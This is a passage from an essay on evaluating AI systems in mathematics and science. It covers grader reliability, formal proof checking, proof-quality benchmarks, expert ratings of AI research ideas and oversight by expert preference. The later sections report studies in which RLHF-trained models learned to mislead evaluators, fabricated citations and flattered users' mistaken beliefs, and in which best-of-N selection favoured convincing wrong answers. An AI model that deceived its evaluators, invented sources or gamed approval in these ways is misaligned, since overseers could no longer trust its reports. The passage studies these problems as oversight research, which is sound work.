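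Such results show what AI can do at its best, whereas a benchmark shows how often it succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not". They gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. OpenAI did disclose its number of attempts in October, when it released results on 372 topics from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven.

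### How reliable the graders are

Refereeing First Proof took about a day and a half of expert time per answer, as thirty referees met for two days to read 39 answers. One way to reduce that time is to have a single mathematician grade each answer. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician who wrote a problem scores each model's answer from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), and the website hides which model wrote it until grading is finished. The grader also marks errors and achievements, such as a key insight.

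When other judges regraded a small sample of answers, they agreed about 90% of the time on overall progress, but their agreement varied more on the separate marks. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to taste, since one mathematician may find useful what another does not. The result supports using one grader for progress, with some caution, and several for usefulness or insight. Problem authors know their own problem well, but they may be too generous to a proof that resembles theirs. They also have no solution to compare with for 23 of the 77 problems, which are open questions.

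Replacing the experts with an AI judge would save more time, but the judge may pass proofs that experts would fail. In *QEDBench* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues tested seven AI judges on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level theorems. Forty-eight experts had spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, usually two to a problem, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts failed.

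A judge can have nearly the same pass rate as the experts and still be unreliable on individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts'. But out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed, errors that largely cancelled out in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts across the widest range of subjects, but it passed 38% of the proofs they had failed, and these made up about one in six of all the proofs it passed.

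Some judges were also too strict in complex analysis, where they marked proofs down for omitting steps that experts considered too obvious to write out. Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best judges available now, but the method of counting errors of both leniency and strictness is worth copying.

All these figures depend on the experts being right, but experts make mistakes, and in physics AI models have found errors in their answer keys. A wrong verdict matters more when other researchers reuse it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI proof checkers against the verdicts of First Proof's referees on 16 proofs. The referees judged only three of the proofs correct, so if they were wrong about one of those three, a checker's measured ability to recognise correct proofs could change by a third.

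### What machine checking changes

A proof assistant removes most of this uncertainty. In Lean, the one most AI projects use, someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so experts no longer need to vouch for the argument. The Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result has about 600,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, but nobody has to read them all to know that the conclusion follows.

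Experts still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many *twin primes*, pairs of primes that differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. The Lean statement, however, requires only infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by *at most* 2. An AI system could then pair every prime with itself, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, because Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. A mathematician can find the mistake in this statement by reading one line, but in research she may also have to check many definitions on which the statement depends.

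Lean checks only the code. If an AI system also writes an explanation in English, the explanation may contain an error that the code doesn't, or follow a different argument. If readers will learn from the English version, someone needs to check it too.

Once experts no longer have to check each step, they can spend their time judging whether a proof is clear, gives insight or helps with other problems. These questions arise for formal proofs too. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone write formal proofs in ways people tend not to prefer.

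### What mathematicians want from a correct proof

First Proof's referees complained even about proofs that they had passed. They found that AI systems often wrote out routine steps in detail and rushed the hardest ones. One proof included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. None of the answers to problems 2 and 7 had a diagram, although mathematicians in those areas rely on diagrams. The editors rated one proof essentially flawless, but a referee described it as the known human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Such proofs settle whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods for the next problem. Exposition was still a problem in October, when a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for it.

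Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, try to measure such qualities automatically. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 competition problems for school students and scores AI models on five measures:

- how concise their proofs are
- how little calculation they need
- how easy their ideas are to follow
- how varied a model's proofs of the same result are
- whether a model can use a method that someone requests

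To measure conciseness, an AI model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the proof's score is its original length divided by its shortened length. A proof that shrinks from 600 words to 200 scores 3, and another proof of the same result that shrinks from 300 to 200 scores 1.5, so the second counts as more concise. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions.

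ProofRank compares two models' proofs only when both are correct, and Petrov and colleagues tested the effect of dropping this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the problems and Step-3.5-Flash solved 34%. Among correct proofs, the published ratings imply that GPT-5.6 Sol's proof would be more concise in about 82% of comparisons. Including wrong proofs lowers this to 45%. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong proofs were often short, high-level arguments, and a proof that leaves out the hard part will look concise.

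Except for the use of requested methods, ProofRank's measures were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved, so accuracy is a poor guide to how its proofs read. But ProofRank relies on AI judges for most of its measures and doesn't show which qualities working mathematicians value, so researchers still have to ask them. Petrov and colleagues note that an expert may want a short proof and a student a longer one. They also found that telling models to be as brief as possible lowered the typical model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, because the models began to skip important steps.

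### A two-stage study

First Proof's problem 7 came close to being an expert preference study by accident. All four systems solved it, so referees read four correct proofs of the same theorem, and several compared the writing without being asked to rank it. Some thought ProofCouncil's proof was the closest to what a mathematician would write, while others chose ChatGPT's. They agreed that the UCLA system's proof was too badly written to publish.

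A planned study might compare two AI systems, X and Y, on 40 theorems whose proofs are not yet published. Two specialists first approve the formal statement of each theorem. If a system supplies Lean code, Lean checks the code and a referee checks the written proof. If there is no code, two referees look for errors without knowing which system wrote the proof, and a third settles any disagreement. Referees also record how long they took, because a proof that takes a week to check is less useful than one that takes an hour. The researchers correct any minor errors and record the changes.

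In the second stage, new experts read all the correct proofs of one theorem, including the human author's, in the same typeface and in random order. They may still recognise the AI proofs by their style, as Li and colleagues' comparison with Euclid suggests. The experts could answer this question:

> All these proofs are correct. Suppose you had to prove a similar theorem next week. Rank the proofs by how much you would like to work from each one. Ties are allowed. What decided your first choice?

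The results for X and Y might look like this.

| First stage | Theorems | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems correct | 16 | Experts prefer X on 6 and Y on 10 |
| Only X correct | 16 | No comparison |
| Only Y correct | 4 | No comparison |
| Neither correct | 4 | No comparison |

X proved 32 theorems and Y proved 20, but on the 16 theorems that both proved, experts preferred Y's proof 10 times. If a wrong proof always lost to a correct one, X would win by 22 theorems to 14. A mathematician who mainly needs to know whether her lemmas are true should choose X, and one who wants to learn from the proofs might try Y first. Researchers should publish the full table of outcomes, because either result alone would mislead one of them.

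The second stage also covers only theorems that both systems can prove, which are probably the easier ones. This may not matter much for the ranking. When Petrov and colleagues kept only the problems that most models had solved, the rankings hardly changed, though these were school competition problems rather than research problems.

Sample size is a bigger problem. Ten wins out of 16 is compatible with a true preference for Y anywhere between about 35% and 85%. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 194 independent comparisons. If both systems succeed on only 40% of the theorems, researchers would need to start with 485 theorems. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per answer, checking both systems' answers to all 485 would take about 1,500 days of expert time. Machine checking could remove much of that work. Researchers could also use shorter theorems, or test only for a large preference.

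Experts may prefer a proof without learning more from it, because a smooth argument can make readers feel they understand more than they do. To test this, researchers could give each member of another group one proof at random, then ask them to prove a variation of the theorem. If readers of Y's proofs did no better than readers of X's, the experts' preference for Y would be weak evidence that its proofs are more useful.

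A strict first stage also discards wrong proofs that contain good ideas. First Proof's referees rejected ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4, although it went beyond the existing literature and said clearly that it had not proved the result. A mathematician stuck on that problem might well have wanted to read it. Researchers who want to know how well AI helps with unfinished work could mark every known error in the failed attempts and rank them separately by which one a specialist would rather continue.

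## Judging research ideas and papers, and whether preferences predict results

A research idea, unlike a finished proof, cannot be checked until someone has carried it out, so experts who compare ideas are making predictions. *Predictive validity* is how well such judgements predict what happens later. If the idea experts prefer in each pair usually gives better results, their preferences have high predictive validity. If it does so only half the time, their preferences predict results no better than chance.

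To measure whether preferences predict results, researchers have to collect preferences, carry out the ideas (including the unpopular ones) and compare the results with the preferences. This is expensive, and few have tried it. The best evidence so far comes from two linked studies of research ideas.

### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of AI systems that work with text, to write one idea each. All the ideas were about *prompting*, getting better answers from a model by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, then ranked the distinct ones, only about 200 per topic.

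The study compared three sets of 49 ideas: one from the researchers, one of the program's own top choices, and one that Si picked by hand from the program's output. An AI model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small test experts then did no better than chance at telling human ideas from AI ones. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores per idea, from 1 to 10.

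| | Human ideas | AI ideas, program's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty, and the hand-picked set also scored significantly higher for excitement. No other difference was significant. The human ideas were probably typical rather than outstanding. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

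The reviewers agreed very little. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and tested whether one half's ratings predicted which ideas the other half had put in the top or bottom quarter. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66% and 72% for papers submitted to two large AI conferences, whose reviewers can see results. Each idea had only two to four reviews, so a high score could easily be due in large part to luck. Overall scores also correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

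### Rating the same ideas after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

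| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on each measure, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant on all four.

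This supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, the AI ideas' deficit after execution is not significant on any score. It becomes significant on several scores only if the analysis wrongly treats all 181 reviews as independent. Neither group did well in absolute terms, since an overall score of 4 meant "Ok but not good enough" for a major AI conference.

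The early ratings were also little help in picking out individual ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. But with only 24 AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the ratings could still have had some predictive value. Random error in the ratings also pulls the correlation towards zero:

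observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.3. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% power takes about 85 ideas, or nearly 9,000 hours of work at 103 hours per idea.

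### Why the AI ideas lost more

One explanation is that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas. They had no results, so some assumed a method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After execution, nearly all reviewers considered how well the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. But the first reviewers made the same kind of assumption about human ideas, so this explains the larger drop for AI ideas only if the gap between how promising an idea sounded and how well it worked was wider for them.

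Execution may also have changed the AI ideas more. In six of the 24 AI projects, researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. The first reviewers had liked one of these ideas partly because native speakers would rate the output. However, when Si and colleagues left those six projects out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Researchers made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas, all to experimental details, and reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Researchers spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers gave the code for both the same average score.

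A third possibility is that the second panel had different standards. Going by the names in the acknowledgements, only about 20 of its 58 members had reviewed ideas for the first study. Greater strictness alone would not explain the results, because it would have lowered the scores of both human and AI ideas, and the human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. But the second panel may have cared more about something the AI projects did badly, such as rigorous experiments. Researchers could test this by giving half of the second panel the original proposals and the other half the finished projects.

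Luck probably also contributed to the AI ideas' larger drop in effectiveness scores. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas led by only about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness, but among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, they led by 1.2. If the extra lead was only luck, it would have disappeared in any second round of ratings. Measured from the full study's averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, a difference of 1.1 points instead of 1.8. Luck could therefore explain up to about two fifths of the 1.8-point difference. It explains little of the drop in novelty scores, where the AI ideas' lead was about the same in the full study as among the 43 ideas.

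Overrating seems the most likely main cause of the drop, because the evidence for the other explanations accounts for only part of it. But the finding comes from 43 projects on one kind of research, with ideas from a 2024 model. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the before-and-after design as of December 2026. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also attributes the gap to the ideas and their judges, but reinterprets the same data. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) tests a way to improve AI proposals, but compares them only before execution.

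The closest new evidence is from economics. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research was 2.23 standard deviations behind human research in idea quality and 0.90 behind in execution. This supports the view that weak ideas were the main problem, but it doesn't show whether experts could have spotted them in advance.

### Auditing a study of AI-written papers

Experts who compare finished papers have more information, but they may still be unable to tell whether the findings are true. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoDaS, a system that searches smartwatch and phone data for signs of disease and writes up its findings. In 34 sessions, fifteen experts rated manuscripts by CoDaS and three other AI systems. They did not know which system had written each manuscript, and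 all the manuscripts had the same layout. The experts clearly preferred those by CoDaS.

A reader can first check who built the winning system. In this study the authors built it themselves, and most of them work at Google. Two of the three rivals, AI co-scientist and Data Science Agent, are also Google systems, while the third, Biomni, is a biomedical research agent from another team. Several of AI co-scientist's developers co-wrote the CoDaS paper, which makes it less likely that AI co-scientist was badly configured.

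The rival systems, however, were designed for different jobs from CoDaS. Data Science Agent runs a fixed series of analyses and does not search the literature or propose hypotheses. AI co-scientist mainly generates and refines hypotheses, and one expert described its output as "just suggestions of ideas". On the largest dataset, CoDaS worked for 8.3 hours, AI co-scientist for 7 hours, Biomni for 12 minutes and Data Science Agent for less than 3 minutes. CoDaS was built to write this kind of paper, so it is unsurprising that its papers were better. It would have been more informative to compare them with a human-written manuscript, or with one written by the same underlying AI model given simple instructions and eight hours.

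Experts scored CoDaS, Biomni and Data Science Agent in the same 21 sessions, so those comparisons were paired. AI co-scientist had 13 separate sessions, and Kim and colleagues give no reason for this. Experts may score a manuscript more generously when they see it beside a worse one, which could have raised CoDaS's scores but not AI co-scientist's. The gap in average scores, 3.74 out of 5 for CoDaS and 2.04 for AI co-scientist, is probably too large for this effect to explain all of it. Including a CoDaS manuscript in every AI co-scientist session would have removed the doubt.

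Each claim rests on a small number of judgements. The intervals in the table treat judgements as independent, although 15 people supplied all of them.

| Claim about CoDaS | Evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts did not reject it in 86% of reviews | 18 of 21 verdicts | The interval is 64% to 97%, and 8 of the 18 verdicts asked for major revisions |
| Experts never rejected its work on insulin resistance | 8 of 8 verdicts | The true share could be as low as 63% |
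| Experts ranked it first 69% of the time | 9 of 13 rankings | The interval is 39% to 91% |
| Experts would keep 57% of its text | 21 estimates | Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95% |
| It makes fewer errors | 3 flagged problems, against 51 in 55 reviews of rivals | Experts can flag only the errors they notice |

The rankings are also hard to interpret. They cover all four systems, but the experts supposedly scored AI co-scientist in separate sessions, so it is unclear how they could have ranked it against the other three.

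The manuscripts also covered only three datasets, two about depression and one about insulin resistance. The 21 CoDaS reviews were split 9, 4 and 8 across them. The result is good evidence that CoDaS wrote better manuscripts than Biomni and Data Science Agent on these datasets, but weak evidence of how it would do on others.

Finally, a reader should ask what the experts could verify. They read each manuscript in a document viewer beside a scoring form, which was enough to find wrong references and a confidence interval that did not contain its own estimate. In a rival's manuscript, they noticed that a measurement used to predict a disease was part of the disease's definition. But the experts couldn't tell from a manuscript whether a reported correlation existed in the data. When Kim and colleagues asked what would make such findings publishable, 85% of responses included confirmation in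 an independent group of patients and 47% included a code review. Another 15% stated that the findings would never be publishable without human involvement.

The findings were modest. A model using basic personal information explained 18.8% of the variation in depression scores, and adding CoDaS's five best signals raised this to 22.8%. None of the signals has been confirmed in a separate group of people with the same outcome measure. The experts' preference is therefore much better evidence about the manuscripts' quality as drafts than about whether the signals are real.

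### Comparing AI papers with published ones

CoDaS was compared only with other AI systems, so its study can't show how its papers compare with human work. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human papers with those of a system that devises, tests and writes up methods for medical AI. Ten experts rated 20 papers without knowing their sources. The system had written five, and the other 15 were human papers published at MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM, five from each conference. The researchers removed the original fonts and layouts.

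The experts gave the AI papers scores "broadly aligned" with those of the published ones. The largest gap Wu and colleagues mention was in how thoroughly the papers tested their methods, where the AI papers averaged 3.44 out of 5 and the published ones 3.68. They write in the abstract that the system's papers approach the level of MICCAI and consistently surpass those from ISBI and BIBM. That ranking matches the scores of an AI reviewer, which gave the system's papers 4.60 out of 10, MICCAI papers 4.86, BIBM papers 4.06 and ISBI papers 3.74.

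All 20 papers were about one task, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. This makes them easier to compare. But researchers have worked on the task for years, and there are public datasets, standard measures and plenty of published code, so an AI system can do well by combining known methods. The result is weak evidence about research where someone first has to decide what to measure or collect the data.

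Five papers per source is also too few to show that two sources are equally good. If the average scores of papers from the same source typically differ by about half a point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of five is about 0.7 points, roughly three times the gap of 0.24.

Another problem is that Wu and colleagues favoured highly cited human papers, which specialists may recognise even without their original layout. Those papers may also seem less novel now because others have copied their methods. The researchers explain how they chose the human papers, but they don't say whether the system wrote only five papers or they selected five from a larger number.

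The experts scored novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility, but not how well the proposed method worked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system's methods do not yet perform as well as the best existing ones. A hospital choosing eye-screening software would care more about performance than about anything the experts rated. A conference on AI scientists later accepted one of the system's papers. The conference accepted 36.8% of its 114 submissions, so its review was a real test by outsiders, but they too judged the paper rather than the method's use on patients.

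### Adding later outcomes to a study

The most direct way to measure predictive validity is to follow up on the items that experts have judged. Researchers should randomly select which ideas to carry out, or at least include some that the experts disliked, because a laboratory that tries only its experts' favourites won't find out whether the rejected ideas would have done better.

Comparing ideas in pairs makes the result easy to understand. Suppose experts choose between two ideas in each of 60 pairs, and the laboratory then carries out all 120. If the experts' favourite does better in 39 pairs, their accuracy is 65%, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 77%. The laboratory should define "better" before it starts, preferably as a measured result, because another round of reviews may repeat the first reviewers' biases. Si and colleagues suggested that AI agents could eventually carry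 out the ideas, but considered them too unreliable in 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, though researchers would still need to check that they implement human and AI ideas equally well.

For papers that report a finding, replication is a better test of expert preferences than journal acceptance. Researchers could test the main associations from each system's manuscripts on a new group of people and count how many recur in the same direction and at a similar size. If experts prefer one system's manuscripts but its findings recur no more often than its rivals', the experts were probably responding to the writing or the apparent rigour.

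A less expensive version is to withhold part of the data from every system and test the findings on it later. This is useful because a correlation can reverse in data that wasn't used to find it. In the CoDaS study, the timing of incoming evening phone calls had a correlation of −0.145 with symptoms of depression and anxiety in the data where CoDaS found the signal, but +0.435 in data that CoDaS had set aside.

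Follow-up can take months or years, so researchers may also want to test the raters on *resolved cases*, whose outcomes are known to the researchers but not to the raters. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five drawn from 25 experts predicted which idea had worked better in each of 45 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides a much larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards, with each pair labelled with the idea that scored higher. But experts may remember some of the results, and leaderboards leave out most ideas that failed, so unpublished projects would make a better test.

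Raters can also give a probability to show how confident they are. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a rater gives idea A an 80% chance of beating idea B. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if A wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it loses. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a panel that averages more than 0.25 is less useful than assuming even odds without a panel.

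Identifying the best individual raters takes many resolved cases. A rater who gets 27 of 45 pairs right has an accuracy of 60%, but the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 74%, so she may have been guessing. A few dozen cases are better used to test the panel as a whole.

Even one item with a known answer can show whether raters understand the question. In a separate part of the CoDaS study, 12 clinicians rated 17 possible signs of disease. One was a ratio of two blood fats, which CoDaS had rejected because doctors can already calculate it from routine tests. The clinicians gave it 4.83 out of 5 for being a genuine association but only 1.50 for adding anything to existing tests, as well-informed raters should. They gave the evening phone calls the lowest score for being genuine, 1.75. But they mentioned in their comments that the correlation had changed direction, so they had evidently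 seen the later result rather than predicted it. To test whether clinicians can recognise an unreliable finding in advance, researchers would have to show them only the first correlation.

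## Overseeing AI systems that know more than the experts

*Oversight* of an AI system means checking what it produces and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. This gets harder as systems improve, because an expert may have to approve a calculation that she couldn't have done herself. Asking her which of two answers is better seems a promising way round this, since choosing an answer usually takes less knowledge than writing one. The argument for relying on such choices has three premises:

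1. Experts can recognise better work that they could not have produced.
2. Their errors are not systematic, so mistakes in different directions cancel out when many experts vote.
3. Nobody has optimised the system to please them.

If all three hold, even mediocre judges can oversee a very capable system. Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of a panel of 101 will then be right about 98% of the time. But if something about the worse answer appeals to all of them, so that each has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and even less often with a bigger panel.

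### Recognising work one could not have produced

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is correct. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can order the blood test that confirms it. Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case, since a program does the checking.

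This advantage disappears when the only way to check an answer is to redo the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so the researchers graded AI systems by comparing their numbers with the specialists'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average.

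The researchers had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked these answers and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra was right in every case. Before the researchers found these errors, anyone who trusted the specialists' solutions would have preferred the wrong answer.

The specialists did recognise the better answer in the end, which gives the first premise some support. It also suggests a useful method, in which the expert and the system re-examine the points where they disagree. But this method depends on the expert having already solved the problem, which is the work that oversight by preference is supposed to avoid. It also can't catch an error that the expert and the system share.

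Weaker systems are easier to check. Some of their errors in the physics study would have been obvious to an expert. One problem was set in four dimensions, but two models used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes, such as taking starting values from a relevant paper instead of the slightly different ones in the question. An expert who has learned to spot obvious errors may have little practice with subtle ones.

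Faulty answer keys are common in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the question, the reference solution or the grading program was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases checked. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On those three benchmarks, the team checked only questions where every attempt by one model had been marked wrong, so the audit could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

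### Errors that do not cancel out

Experts in a field share training, habits and tastes, so they may well err in the same direction. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 did so. The scientists tended to rate a hypothesis as more feasible and more likely to be true the more it resembled one of their own. They were also more willing to adopt such hypotheses, even though they found them less novel.

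Experts' preference for ideas close to their own may partly reflect good judgement rather than bias. Authors have usually tested their own hypotheses, and an idea close to one that held up may be more likely to be true. If each expert favours her own approach, these preferences will partly balance out on a panel with varied approaches. The danger is greatest when nearly everyone in a field favours the same approach, because a correct answer that departs from it will lose the vote however many people take part.

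Raters may also favour answers that agree with whoever asked the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons. An agreeable answer feels more supportive, and a rater who shares the questioner's mistake will think the answer that repeats it is correct. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answers. Study designers can have someone else rate the answers to each expert's questions without waiting for this conjecture to be tested.

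### What picking the best of many answers does

Suppose an AI system answers doctors' questions about drug interactions. Sixty percent of its answers are correct, 35% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing because they cite an impressive trial that doesn't exist. Doctors who don't look up the trial prefer the convincing wrong answers to the correct ones, and the correct ones to the plainly wrong ones.

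In a study that pairs a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the doctors would choose correctly 87.5% of the time, because only one wrong answer in eight is convincing. But suppose the system writes several answers to every question, and the hospital uses the one the doctors like best.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer is wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|
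| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

Letting doctors choose between two or four answers helps, because the answers are unlikely to all be plainly wrong. With 64 answers, at least one is nearly always wrong but convincing, and the doctors choose it. Their satisfaction rises with each row of the table, so a hospital that tracked only satisfaction would see steady improvement.

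Shapira and colleagues proved a general formula for this effect. Let g be 1 for an answer with some fault and 0 for any other answer. Let U be the answer's position in the raters' ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Picking the best of N answers changes the share of faulty ones by

N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

The covariance is positive when faulty answers are over-represented near the top of the ranking, and a larger N gives the very top more weight. In the example, the convincing fakes fill the top 5% of the ranking, so their average U is 0.975, compared with 0.5 for all answers. For N = 2 the covariance is 0.05 × (0.975 − 0.5) = 0.02375. Doubling it gives an increase of 4.75 percentage points, from 5% to 9.75%, shown as 10% in the table.

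In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, so people rarely have to judge every answer. Developers then train the AI system to score well on the reward model. Bias in the comparisons can pass into the reward model, but counting wins doesn't always show the direction of that bias. Suppose each pair contains one answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. In nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and in the tenth they choose it 1% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model works with log-odds, which are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 for the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model gives slightly higher scores on average to answers that correct the user, even though raters preferred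 the agreeing answer in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a system agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the rest. So selection by preference can make a system more truthful, but only where the preferences already favour correct answers. The researchers also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making the problem worse. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when the user only hints at the belief.

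### When training rewards approval

There is evidence that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training also made the model use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

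Fake citations are a good test case because they look as convincing as real ones until someone checks them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open AI models. Some versions had only learned to predict text, while others had also gone through *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also trained a simple judge on surface features of citations, without data on which ones existed. The judge preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they cited more.

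This doesn't prove that rewarding approval caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked, even if it has no real ones to give. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but the increase wasn't largest there. Settling the cause would require changing the reward during training, which this study didn't do.

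Experts are probably harder to fool than the raters in most of this research when they can compare an answer with something else. The Korean radiologists, who had the X-ray in front of them, noticed Lingshu's errors despite its clear prose. An expert who sees only the answer and has ten minutes to judge it is less able to notice such errors.

Developers can optimise for a panel's answers without training on them, so using a panel only for measurement does not make the third premise safe. If they build 20 versions and release the one the panel likes best, they have selected for whatever pleases the panel, as in the example of the 64 answers. The panel's approval is then weak evidence that the released version is good. Testing that version on a fresh panel would remove the part of its score that came from luck, but not the part that came from a weakness both panels share.

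### Sandwiching

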